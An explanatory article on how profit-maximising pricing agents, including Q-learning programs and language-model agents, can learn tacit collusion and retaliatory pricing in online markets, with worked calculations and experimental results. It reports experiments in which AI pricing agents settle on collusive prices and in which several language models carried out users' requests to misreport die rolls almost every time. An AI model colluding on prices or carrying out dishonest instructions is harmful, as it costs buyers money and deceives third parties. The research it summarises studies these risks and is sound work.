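# How pricing agents given only a profit goal can end up colluding in online markets

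## Competitive prices, collusive prices and pricing software

Algorithmic pricing means letting software decide what a seller charges. Airlines and hotels have done it for decades. On online marketplaces, even a small shop can now rent a pricing agent, which is software that sets a seller's prices with little or no human approval.

Two sellers offer rival coffee grinders on the same marketplace. Each uses its own pricing agent, instructed only to maximise profit. The sellers have never been in contact, and neither has told its software how to treat a competitor. Some months later, both grinders sell for much more than before, and both sellers earn more. Costs or demand may have risen, or the software may have misjudged how many buyers a higher price would drive away. Or each agent may have settled into keeping its price high as long as the other does and cutting it when the other cuts, so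 that neither gains by undercutting. If nobody designed or told the agents to do this, the outcome is autonomous algorithmic collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in simulated markets that fairly simple learning programs can reach this outcome by trial and error. They also pointed out that it would escape current antitrust policy, which typically targets explicit agreements.

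### What counts as a high price, and what counts as collusion

Economists define the competitive price as the price at which no seller could earn more in a single period by changing its own price while the others keep theirs. Game theorists call this the one-period Nash equilibrium. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit, and is what one owner of all the products would charge. Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive, whatever its cause.

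Collusion, one possible cause, can be explicit or tacit. Explicit collusion rests on communication or agreement between sellers. In a 2016 British case, two sellers of posters and frames had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK marketplace and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) treats such cases as traditional price-fixing with a new tool. Tacit collusion needs no contact between sellers. Each keeps its price up because it expects the others to react if it cuts. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, distinguishes the two by the information sellers rely on. Explicit collusion can run through a private side channel, while tacit collusion uses only what is publicly visible in the market.

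A high price without such expected reactions is not collusion in the economist's sense. Calvano and colleagues insist on this for a practical reason. A seller whose software overprices by mistake earns less than it could, and will probably replace the software once that becomes clear. But if the high price is the most profitable response to the rival's software, the seller has no reason to change anything.

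### A market with two sellers

All of these terms can be worked out in the small market that Calvano and colleagues used for their simulations. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes this kind of market, a two-seller market with "logit" demand, as the standard benchmark in research on algorithmic collusion. Each potential buyer takes one unit from seller 1, one unit from seller 2, or nothing. The share of potential buyers who choose seller *i* is

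$$q_i=\frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the seller's price and $a$ is product quality, which is 2 for both sellers. The outside option $a_0$, the appeal of buying nothing, is 0. Differentiation, $\mu$, is set at 0.25 and measures how much buyers' tastes divide between the two products. As $\mu$ approaches zero, all buyers choose the cheaper product. Each unit costs $c=1$ to supply, so a seller's profit per potential buyer is $(p_i-1)\,q_i$.

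If both sellers charge 1.473, the exponential term for each product is about 8.23 and the term for buying nothing is 1. Each seller serves 8.23/17.46, or 47.1 percent, of potential buyers and earns 0.473 on each sale, for a profit of 0.223.

To see that this is the competitive price, let one seller consider a slightly higher one. It would collect a little more from every buyer who stays and lose its margin on every buyer who leaves. With logit demand the two effects cancel when

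$$p-c=\frac{\mu}{1-q}$$

and at a share of 0.471 the right-hand side is 0.25/0.529, or 0.473, exactly the margin the seller already has. The competitive price in this market therefore stands 47 percent above cost. Buyers who prefer one grinder do not desert it over a small difference in price, and that gives each seller some room without any collusion. A healthy markup is weak evidence of anything.

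A single owner of both products loses a sale only when a buyer stops buying altogether, not when the buyer switches from one grinder to the other. The condition therefore becomes $p-c=\mu/(1-2q)$, where $1-2q$ is the share of potential buyers who buy nothing. It holds at a price of 1.925, where each product sells to 36.5 percent of potential buyers and 27.0 percent buy nothing, giving a margin of 0.25/0.270, or about 0.925. Profit is 0.337 per product. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2023) reports the same competitive and collusive prices for this market, 1.4729 and 1.9250.

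Simulation studies usually condense their results into one number, the profit gain index, which is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture. If $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller, then here

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-0.2229}{0.3375-0.2229}$$

so the index is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. Sellers averaging a profit of 0.30 would score 0.67.

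The index does not rise in proportion to price, because profit climbs quickly just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price. Banerjee's learning sellers ended up at an average price of 1.646, which is 38 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Two sellers who both charged that price steadily would each earn 0.288, an index of 0.57. A percentage based on prices therefore cannot be compared directly with one based on profits. Small positive values of the index also mean little. The simulated sellers of Calvano and colleagues choose from 15 prices that do not include the exact competitive price, and rounding up to the next available price already produces an index of about 0.12.

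### Why a seller would refuse to undercut

If both sellers charge 1.925, either can immediately increase its profit by cutting its price. If the other seller stays at 1.925, the most profitable price is about 1.66.

| Situation | Price of seller 1 | Price of seller 2 | Share of seller 1 | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 47% | 0.2229 | 0.2229 |
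| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 36% | 0.3375 | 0.3375 |
| Seller 1 undercuts | 1.662 | 1.925 | 62% | 0.4117 | 0.2008 |

The cut raises seller 1's profit by 22 percent for that period, mostly at seller 2's expense. If the two sellers competed only once, the high price would not hold.

They meet again, though, and seller 2 can answer. Suppose seller 1 expects that any cut will send both prices down to the competitive level for good. Let the discount factor $\delta$ be the weight that seller 1 gives today to a unit of profit one period later: 0 for a seller who cares only about the present, close to 1 for a patient one. Holding the high price is worth 0.3375 in every period. Undercutting is worth 0.4117 once and 0.2229 in every period after that. Holding pays if

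$$\frac{0.3375}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;0.4117+\frac{\delta\,(0.2229)}{1-\delta}$$

which rearranges to

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{0.4117-0.3375}{0.4117-0.2229}=\frac{0.0742}{0.1888}\approx 0.39$$

Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 40 percent. Their sellers have a discount factor of 0.95, at which holding the price is worth 6.75, compared with 4.65 for undercutting.

The result also holds when retaliation is much milder than the extreme case of permanent punishment. If both sellers respond to a price cut by charging the competitive price for one period and then return to 1.925, the seller who cuts gains 0.0742 in the current period and loses 0.1146 in the next. This deters any seller with a discount factor above 0.65. This is a reward-punishment strategy, which keeps prices high as long as rivals do and responds to undercutting with temporary price cuts.

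Collusion is easier to sustain when periods are short, because rivals can respond to a price cut sooner. A shop that changes its prices once a season has a whole season to profit from a cut before a rival responds. If the rival's software responds within minutes, the gain lasts only minutes, and almost no owner values profit a few minutes from now much less than profit today. According to a 2021 Japan Fair Trade Commission study summarised by the OECD, pricing algorithms make collusion easier to reach and sustain by making markets more transparent and making competitors interact more often. Canada's Competition Bureau adds that collusion is also easier to sustain with fewer firms and higher barriers to entry.

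The inequality shows that high prices can last once both sellers expect retaliation, but it doesn't explain how two programs with no contact would come to charge 1.925 and retaliate against price cuts. Two sellers who charge 1.473 forever are also in equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing its price alone.

### Who pays for it

Collusive prices hurt buyers. In the same market, for example, 94 out of every 100 potential buyers buy a grinder at the competitive price, but only 73 do at the monopoly price. Those 73 each pay 0.452 more, an increase of 31 percent. The 21 who no longer buy would each have paid more than the 1.00 that a grinder costs to supply.

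The usual welfare measure for logit demand, $\mu$ times the logarithm of the denominator in the demand formula, puts a value on both kinds of harm. When prices rise from the competitive to the monopoly level, buyers lose 38.8 per 100 potential buyers and the two sellers together gain 22.9. The remaining 15.9 is the value lost from sales that no longer happen. Neither seller would see anything wrong in its accounts, because profit, the software's only goal, has risen by half.

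These calculations compare the competitive price with the monopoly price. Sellers who stop partway to the monopoly price do less damage, and real markets have more than two sellers and products of unequal quality. Measurement is needed to determine how far prices have moved in practice.

### What pricing software does

Online sellers call these tools repricers. *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) surveys 185 of them from 130 firms, using the vendors' websites and trial accounts. A typical repricer monitors competitors' offers, calculates a new price for each of hundreds or thousands of products, and posts it without human intervention, usually within a few minutes. About half the tools can follow or ignore particular competitors, and 31 percent track rivals' stock levels, so that a seller can charge more once a rival has run out. On Amazon, much of the effort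 goes into winning the "Buy Box", the button used for more than 80 percent of purchases, by one estimate. Amazon does not publish the exact rule for awarding it, but a low price helps.

Most repricers follow fixed rules that the seller sets. One tool in the survey lets a seller keep its price five euros above the cheapest competitor's, as long as that price still covers cost plus five euros. Other rules undercut rivals by a small step and raise the price back to a high level at regular intervals. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of e-commerce data, reports that the vendors developed this "resetting" to avoid all-out price competition, hoping that competitors would follow the increase. Such a rule may well lead to high prices, but a person has chosen it and can read what it does.

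With self-learning software, the seller picks a goal and the software works out the pricing. Calzolari and Hanspach describe a product from the vendor BQool that lets sellers choose strategies ranging from maximum turnover to maximum profit per unit. Such tools may try out prices just to learn how buyers and rivals respond, and they can act differently in the same conditions from one month to the next. Language models are a newer source of pricing advice. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) note in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* that sellers may ask them about pricing strategy and that some repricers may build such advice in.

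Cost is not a major barrier to using pricing software. Among tools that publish their fees, the median monthly fee for a small shop was 197 euros for tools priced in euros and 75 dollars for tools priced in dollars. Amazon gives its sellers a simple rule-based repricer for free.

People outside the marketplaces can't easily see which sellers use pricing software, so researchers mostly infer it from prices, and their estimates vary with the method. The best-known early study covered some 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon in 2015. Calvano and colleagues cite it as finding that more than a third of vendors had automated their pricing, while Calzolari and Hanspach cite it as finding that roughly 30 percent of prices were automated. Calzolari and Hanspach also cite later work suggesting that more than half of sellers on Bol.com, the largest marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium, might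 use pricing algorithms. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) estimates that an average of 31.1 percent of the sellers competing under a given product keyword use pricing software. It counts sellers as users if their prices have a correlation above 0.3 with competitors' prices. That threshold is low enough that a shared change in supply costs could push a seller over it without software, and the method would miss software that responds little to rivals' prices. Together, these estimates suggest that somewhere between a third and a half of sellers on large marketplaces use pricing software, with a wide margin of error.

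Far fewer of them use software that learns. In Calzolari and Hanspach's survey, vendors advertised 55 percent of tools as using artificial intelligence and 27 percent as self-learning. The survey could not verify these claims, and the percentages are shares of products on offer, not weighted by sales. Hillenbrand and colleagues judge rule-based tools to be vastly more common in e-commerce than complex AI tools. Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, found the same among Swedish petrol stations, where rule-based pricing is pervasive and only a handful use AI.

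## What an instruction that names only a goal leaves open

A seller who gives pricing software only a profit goal lets it decide how to treat competitors, a choice the seller would have to make when writing a pricing rule. Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan based an argument on this difference in a 2021 review of how AI can draw people into unethical behaviour. People seldom tell a delegate outright to break a rule. More often they name the result they want and don't ask how the delegate gets it, so they don't have to see the victims and can blame someone else if the harm is discovered. The three researchers expected software to be an especially tempting delegate because few users can follow how it reaches its decisions.

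They also described a case without temptation, in which someone who specifies only a goal and leaves the execution to an algorithm may cause harm without knowing it. Their example was a seller who uses algorithmic pricing in an online market, unaware that the algorithms might coordinate on collusive prices. Their evidence was the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, which involve no human sellers. Their default position was that programmers, designers and users remain responsible for what the software does.

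### The goal written as an objective

In the two-seller market for coffee grinders, "maximise profit" gives seller 1's agent the following objective:

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^{t}\,(p_{1,t}-c)\,q_1(p_{1,t},p_{2,t})\right]$$

This is seller 1's own profit, added up over all periods $t$ and discounted by $\delta$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything the agent can't predict, including what seller 2 will charge.

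The formula includes buyers only through seller 1's sales, $q_1$, so it ignores their losses. Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises seller 1's profit by 11.5 per 100 potential buyers, half of the two sellers' combined gain. Under an objective that gave buyers equal weight, the same move would lower the total by 15.9 per 100 potential buyers.

The profit formula also includes the rival's price. If seller 2 raises its price from 1.473 to 1.925 while seller 1 stays at 1.473, seller 1's profit rises by 65 percent, from 0.223 to 0.368. If seller 1's price today affects seller 2's price tomorrow, seller 1's agent can earn more by using that influence. The objective neither limits how the agent uses rivals' prices nor bans coordination. It counts profit the same whether it comes from a better offer or from a rival competing less aggressively.

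An instruction that names only a profit goal doesn't forbid collusion, and a ban is hard to write. "It's hard to figure out what to rule out," the computer scientist Aaron Roth says of algorithmic pricing in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025). *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that firms may also lack an incentive to tell their agents not to collude, and that enforcers may be unable to verify that firms gave that instruction.

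"Maximise profit" doesn't specify a time horizon, so someone, possibly the vendor, has to choose the discount factor $\delta$. An agent with $\delta=0$ has no reason to pass up a profitable price cut. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) warns that widespread use of learning agents could push prices up because they price for the longer term. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* likewise found, in experiments with language models, that prices were markedly higher with two patient agents than with two short-sighted ones.

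### Units, revenue or profit

Whether an agent gains from high prices can depend on the measure its goal uses. The table shows results per potential buyer for three goals in the same grinder market.

| Goal of both agents | Price at which neither gains by moving alone | Best shared price | Each seller's result at those two prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | Lowest allowed | Lowest allowed | Identical |
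| Revenue | 0.499 | 1.729 | 0.249 and 0.739 |
| Profit | 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.223 and 0.337 |

An agent told to maximize the number of grinders it sells does worse whenever it and its rival both raise prices, because some buyers stop buying altogether. Threatening it with a price war is also pointless, since more grinders sell when both prices are low.

With a revenue goal, competition drives the price down to half of what a grinder costs to supply, so any sensible seller would add a price floor. Even with a floor at cost, both sellers would collect about 50% more revenue at a price of 1.729 than at the floor. Without the floor, if sellers retaliate permanently against any price cut, the high price holds when the discount factor is above about 0.39, almost exactly the threshold under a profit goal. A revenue goal leaves the same opening for collusion as a profit goal, though it may sound more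 competitive.

At least one commercial repricer offers profit per unit as a strategy, and this goal causes a different problem. Profit per unit rises with price no matter how many buyers leave, so an agent that took the goal literally would charge the highest price its settings allow, whatever its rivals did, without any collusion.

Hillenbrand and colleagues trace a shift in business writing from a focus on battles over market share in the 1970s to later books advising managers to put profit first and avoid price wars. With language models, the wording of the prompt can set the emphasis. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes two prompts for pricing agents. One stresses that the agents should not undermine profitability, and the other mentions that undercutting can sell more units.

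A profit goal does not guarantee collusion. Ershov and Lyons (2025), in *Managing Algorithm Development among Third Party Contractors*, collected pricing algorithms from freelance programmers and a language model. On average, these were less sophisticated than Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. Wrong assumptions about demand posed the biggest risk of prices above the competitive level. A short prompt about economic fundamentals helped the freelancers get closer to competitive prices.

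### Do people use a vague goal to cheat?

The other part of the 2021 argument concerns the person giving the instruction. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested it with a standard measure of cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls and were paid according to the number reported for each, from one US cent for a one to six cents for a six. In the first study, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or had to delegate the reporting to a simple program. One group of delegators wrote rules stating which number the program should report for each roll. Another group chose one of three sets of training examples, which were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. The last group set a goal on a seven-position dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 participants,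 made delegation optional, and about half of those offered it accepted.

The two studies gave very similar results. About 95 percent of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who delegated, the share fell to about 75 percent with explicit rules, 50 percent with training examples and 15 percent with a goal. The researchers had not expected the drop under explicit rules, where a participant who wanted to cheat had to spell out the lie.

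The 15 percent figure depends on strict scoring. Only participants who turned the dial all the way to accuracy counted as honest, and a single notch toward profit counted as partial cheating. A dial makes it easy to ask for a little dishonesty, which may explain part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because people who set goals or chose training examples were also more likely to ask for full cheating.

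In a further study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI agent. In about a quarter of the instructions, participants asked for some cheating, roughly the rate seen with explicit rules, with no clear difference between instructions for people and for AI. Compliance differed much more between the human and AI agents. Across the die-roll task and a tax-reporting game, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time. The researchers ran this comparison in January 2025 on models released in 2023 and 2024, so the rates apply to that generation.

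They also tried guardrails, messages meant to prevent the cheating. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, another stated that inaccurate die-roll reports are dishonest, and the last prohibited misreporting under any circumstances. They put each one either in the system prompt, where a developer sets a model's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 responded well to all of them. The other three models still mostly cheated in the die-roll task unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's request. In the tax game, where participants could under-report income that was taxed to benefit the Red Cross, the models complied less often even before guardrails were added, and the prohibition again worked best.

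One sentence can forbid misreporting a die roll, but tacit collusion is harder to forbid because no single act identifies it. A seller in a competitive market may also match a rival's price, or raise its own after a rival does. And the best-performing guardrail has to come from the user, who in this setting is the seller earning the extra profit.

### What the seller knows

These experiments do not show that sellers who ask for profit are asking for collusion. In the die-roll task, misreporting was the only way to earn more, so anyone who turned the dial toward profit could work out what the program would do. A separate group of participants mostly predicted correctly what the program would do after training on each set of examples. A seller, however, can earn profit honestly in many ways, such as finding underpriced products or raising a price when stock runs low, and may never have heard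 that pricing agents can learn to retaliate. Köbis and colleagues note that their tasks had no social component, such as the possibility of collusion.

A seller may not know, or have any particular reason to suspect, that its software's high prices depend on retaliation. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) says that algorithms can learn collusive pricing rules without human intervention, oversight "or even knowledge". Telling such a seller about the retaliation may be enough to change what happens.

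A wilfully blind seller suspects something and avoids finding out. It may notice that a rival's price has followed its own upward for months and choose not to ask the vendor why. The experiments best capture this kind of person, who benefits from a vague instruction and can later deny having meant any harm. Information is less likely to help such a seller. In *Tempted to cheat?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview about the research, Nils Köbis says that explaining how the system works did not reduce unethical use in follow-up work led by Neele Engelmann, but that people were less likely to misuse an option labelled "maximize cheating" than one labelled "maximize profit".

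A seller who intends to collude chooses software or settings to get the collusive price, and can do this without contacting rivals. Hillenbrand and colleagues had 966 participants build pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial repricing tools. Prices were highest when participants read that both sellers would earn more by starting at the top price and then matching each other, and had a button that filled in this strategy. A warning about price wars also raised prices, but access to a chatbot that gave neutral advice did not. Someone who presses that button after reading the explanation knows why the strategy is profitable.

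Sellers can also delegate by choosing software for its track record. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants who chose among agents after seeing their past die-roll reports preferred dishonest ones. A seller who compares repricers by earlier customers' profits might similarly choose a collusive product, knowingly or not, because the profit figures don't show how the software earned them.

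All three sellers can leave the same record. As Zoe Rahwan points out in the interview, we can't tell from a log showing that a user typed "maximize my profit" whether the request was innocent or a veiled command to cheat. Evidence about the seller's state of mind has to come from elsewhere, such as its questions to the vendor or what it did after noticing that rivals followed its price increases. It also becomes harder for a seller to claim it was unaware of the risk as warnings spread. For example, the British competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, said in a blog post, *AI and collusion frontiers opportunities and challenges* (2026), that language-model pricing agents in simulated markets may be prone to collude. Whether a seller should have known is partly a legal question, and the answer may differ between a large retailer and a one-person shop.

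### Will people hand over their prices?

Autonomous algorithmic collusion can happen only if competing sellers let software set their prices. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) studied that decision in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, using a laboratory experiment with 300 participants. Two sellers faced 60 simulated buyers, who bought from the cheaper seller at any price up to 4. Supply cost nothing. If both sellers charged the same price, they sold 30 units each, earning 30 each at a price of 1 and 120 each at a price of 4. Every participant played five repeated games against changing opponents, with a 95 percent chance after each round that the game would continue.

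The pricing agent offered to participants had learned its strategy beforehand through Q-learning. It charged 4 as long as both sellers had charged 4 in the previous round. After any undercutting it dropped to 1, and it returned to 4 once both sellers had charged 1. One group of participants had no access to the agent. In another group, participants could let it set all their prices for a whole game. In the last group, participants could take the agent's price as a recommendation and override it in any round.

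Between 45 and 86 percent of participants used the agent, depending on the group and the game. They were more willing to do so when they could override it, and use declined over time in both groups. The effect on prices reversed as the games went on:

| Average market price | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| No agent available | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation possible | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Recommendations possible | 2.09 | 2.22 |

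When both sellers delegated fully, the price was always 4. But many participants kept control and undercut rivals who had delegated. In about a third of these mixed markets, the human seller repeatedly charged less than 4, accepted the punishment at a price of 1, and then undercut again. Undercutting at 3 and then accepting the punishment earned less over two rounds than staying at 4 (208.5 compared with 234, after discounting). It hurt the other seller far more. Participants who had delegated earned 21.1 per round against such opponents and 90.4 against the rest. Normann and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a desire to beat the opponent. In the recommendation group, participants often set prices above or below the agent's recommendation, which prolonged the punishment phases and kept prices low.

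The result is a reason not to assume that collusive software produces collusive markets. But it applies least well to the unaware seller. Participants knew that the agent aimed at long-run profit, had practised against it and had seen how much it earned against people and against itself. They also had only one price to watch and could think about it every round. An owner with thousands of products and a repricer that updates their prices every few minutes is closer to the participants who delegated fully. When two of those participants met, no person was setting prices who could undercut the agents.

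## How trial-and-error learning arrives at collusive prices

The pricing agent that Normann and colleagues gave their participants had learned its strategy through Q-learning. Christopher Watkins proposed this method in 1989 for a single decision-maker in an environment with fixed rules. When two sellers are both learning, the rules are not fixed, because each seller's environment includes the other, whose strategy keeps changing. No general theorem guarantees that their prices will settle, so researchers run simulations to see whether they do.

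### A table of estimates

A Q-learning agent keeps a table. Each row stands for a situation, usually the prices both sellers charged last period, and each column for a price the agent could charge now. The number in a cell, $Q(s,p)$, is the agent's estimate of the total discounted profit from charging price $p$ in situation $s$ and choosing as well as it can afterwards. The agent starts with rough guesses and knows nothing about demand or its rival's methods. After each period it observes its own profit $\pi$ and the new situation $s'$, and corrects the one cell it has just used. Calvano and colleagues give the rule as

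$$Q(s,p)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves from its old value towards the value in brackets. That value is the profit just earned plus the discounted best estimate for the new situation, so the agent relies on its other estimates, which may still be wrong.

An agent that always picked the price with the highest number in its row would learn little about the other prices, so it sometimes picks a price at random. Calvano and colleagues reduced the probability of a random choice over time as $e^{-\beta t}$, where $t$ counts periods. In their main experiment $\beta$ was $4 \times 10^{-6}$, so the agents chose at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, 14 percent after 500,000 and 2 percent after a million.

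### One update, with numbers

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel's critique of this research, *Artificial Collusion* (2022), limits the grinder market to two prices, 1.473 and 1.925, to follow the learning exactly. Each seller still earns 0.2229 per period if both charge the low price and 0.3375 if both charge the high one. If only one seller charges the low price, it earns 0.3679 and the other earns 0.1180.

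Suppose both agents have learned to charge 1.473 whatever happened before. At a discount factor of 0.95, competing for ever is worth 0.2229/0.05, or about 4.46, and every low-price cell holds that number. In the row for "both charged 1.925", the high-price cell holds 4.353, the value of earning 0.1180 once and then competing again. Now both agents happen to pick 1.925 at random two periods running. In the second period, seller 1's agent starts in that row, charges 1.925, earns 0.3375 and lands in the same row again, where the best estimate is 4.458. With a learning rate of 0.15, the new estimate is

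$$0.85\times4.353+0.15\times(0.3375+0.95\times4.458)=4.386$$

The agent's estimate for the high price has risen but is still below 4.458, so the agent keeps preferring the low price. About five of these coincidences must occur without a setback before it prefers the high price. If seller 2 charges 1.473 in one of those periods, the estimate falls back.

Once the high-price estimate is the larger one for both agents, they choose 1.925 whenever both charged it last period. Each agent's best estimate for the next period is then the same high-price estimate it is updating, so that estimate climbs towards the solution of $Q=0.3375+0.95\,Q$. The solution is 6.75, the value of both agents charging the monopoly price forever. The estimate closes only 0.75 percent of the remaining gap each period, so it takes about 90 periods to get halfway.

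Meanwhile the agents still test the low price now and then. What seller 1's agent learns from undercutting depends on how seller 2's agent responds:

| Response of seller 2's agent to undercutting | Value of undercutting to seller 1 |
|---|---|
| Keeps charging 1.925, so seller 1 can undercut for ever | 7.36 |
| Charges 1.473 once, then both return to 1.925 | 6.67 |
| Charges 1.473 for good | 4.60 |

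Matching is worth 6.75, so undercutting is profitable only against a rival that doesn't respond. Continued experimentation therefore tends to eliminate high prices that aren't protected by retaliation. An agent that ignores undercutting will probably lose sales to its rival until it lowers its estimate of what the high price is worth, while a pair that retaliates can stay at 1.925. If experimentation fades too early, high prices may survive without that protection.

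### The experiment of 2020

Calvano and colleagues gave two agents 15 prices each, evenly spaced from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each agent's table has 3,375 cells, one for each of its 15 prices after each of the 225 possible pairs of last-period prices. The researchers tried a grid of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 sessions for each. They counted a session as settled once neither agent had changed its preferred price after any of those pairs for 100,000 consecutive periods.

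Nearly all sessions settled, taking an average of 850,000 periods at the midpoint of the grid. The profit gain index lay between 0.70 and 0.90 across all the combinations and averaged 0.85 in the main experiment. In 28 percent of the main experiment's sessions, both agents ended up charging the same constant price. In 37 percent they charged different constant prices, and in the rest they cycled through a few prices.

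To see whether this was collusion, the researchers removed the conditions that collusion needs. Agents with no memory of past prices, which cannot retaliate, scored only slightly above the 0.12 that rounding alone can produce. Agents with a discount factor of 0.35, which gave future profits too little weight for retaliation to deter them, scored 0.16. The researchers also calculated how much more each agent could have earned against its rival's final strategy. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, neither agent could have earned more, and the average shortfall was 0.2 percent.

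To test whether the agents would punish a price cut, the researchers waited until prices had settled, then overrode one agent for a single period and made it charge the price that would earn the most against its rival's current price. On average, the rival cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back gradually. When the researchers repeated the test with price cuts of other sizes, the punishment usually ended after five to seven periods. In sessions that had settled at a price of 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. In more than 95 percent of cases, the cut cost the agent more than it gained.

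Some of the agents' behavior looks like punishment and is hard to explain as prices simply drifting back to their earlier level. After one agent was forced to cut its price slightly, both agents priced even lower in the next period. The agent that had made the cut lowered its price again even though its rival's last price was still high, which suggests that it had learned to expect retaliation. Across the grid of learning settings, profits also tended to be higher where punishments were harsher, with a correlation of 0.76.

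Adding sellers weakened the result but did not eliminate it. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. With two agents choosing from 100 prices, it was still 0.70, even though their tables were much larger and they explored the same amount as before.

### Sellers who move in turn

In these simulations, both sellers set their prices at the same time. Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, studied Q-learning sellers who take turns. In the standard model of this kind, each price stays fixed for two periods, and the seller whose turn it is responds to its rival's current price. According to the journal version, *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), the agents can learn collusive equilibria when they have few prices to choose from. With more prices, they increasingly end up in asymmetric cycles, in which sellers undercut each other step by step until one jumps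 back to a high price. Prices still average above the competitive level over the cycle.

Klein's result shows that Q-learning agents can collude without moving simultaneously, and that high average prices can coexist with visible undercutting. A seller who sees frequent price cuts therefore can't conclude that competition is working. Calvano and colleagues doubt that taking turns is realistic for software that can change a price at any time, and they note that committing to hold a price may itself make coordination easier.

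### Hundreds of thousands of periods

How long 850,000 periods would take depends on how often the sellers reprice. The table also gives the time for 50,000 periods, the number a faster learning method needed in a later study.

| Length of one period | 850,000 periods | 50,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8 years | 6 months |
| 1 hour | 97 years | 6 years |
| 1 day | 2,300 years | 137 years |

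A period also has to be long enough for buyers to react to the new price. The simulated agents learn their exact expected profit every period, but a shop that sells three grinders a day learns almost nothing from a five-minute period.

Den Boer and colleagues trace the slowness to the algorithm itself. While a rival still picks most of its prices at random, it can neither reward nor punish, so there is no collusive strategy to learn. In their two-price market, the strategy of punishing once and then returning to the high price becomes an equilibrium only when the chance of a random price falls below 29 percent. Both agents must then also try the high price together several times in quick succession. Phasing out random pricing faster doesn't solve the problem. When it faded ten times as fast, the share of simulations ending in a collusive equilibrium fell from 46 to 16 percent, and when it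 faded a hundred times as fast, the share fell to 1 percent.

They also point out that the collusive profits would come too late to matter much to the sellers. At a discount factor of 0.95, everything earned after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1 percent to the total that the agent is trying to maximise, and during those 165 periods the agents choose prices at random almost every time.

This point assumes that the discount factor of 0.95 reflects a real owner's patience. If a period lasts an hour, an owner with that discount factor would value a euro earned tomorrow at 29 cents today. Real owners are far more patient, so the later profits would matter to them. But Q-learning performs poorly when the discount factor is very high. In the two-price market, the share of simulations ending in a collusive equilibrium fell to zero as the discount factor approached 1, even with ten times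 slower fading.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open problem, but they note that profits begin to rise well before the agents have settled, and that a firm would presumably train its software before using it. A whole session takes only a few seconds of computer time.

### Identical agents in a steady market

Training in advance raises a different problem, because the agents learn to coordinate with one particular rival. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained agents new partners and switched off random exploration, the profit gain index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, likewise report that collusion breaks down when they re-match independently trained agents. They also show that even with only three prices, the two sellers have 101 pairs of strategies that form an equilibrium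 at some discount factor, so agents trained separately are unlikely to pick halves of the same pair.

In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the re-matched agents kept learning and recovered most of what they had lost in less than a tenth of the original time. Training in advance therefore helps, but because the original training took several hundred thousand periods, relearning in a live market can still take tens of thousands.

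Besides their training, the simulated sellers share an algorithm, learning rate, exploration schedule and price list, and they start at the same moment. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that sellers would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise their software this closely. That seems too strong for the choice of algorithm and settings, since two shops can rent the same repricer and keep its defaults without ever communicating. The argument is more convincing for the start date, and for shops that use repricers from different vendors.

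The journal version also reports that the first alternative pricing rule the critics tried outperformed Q-learning. A seller would therefore have good reason to replace Q-learning software long before it learned to collude.

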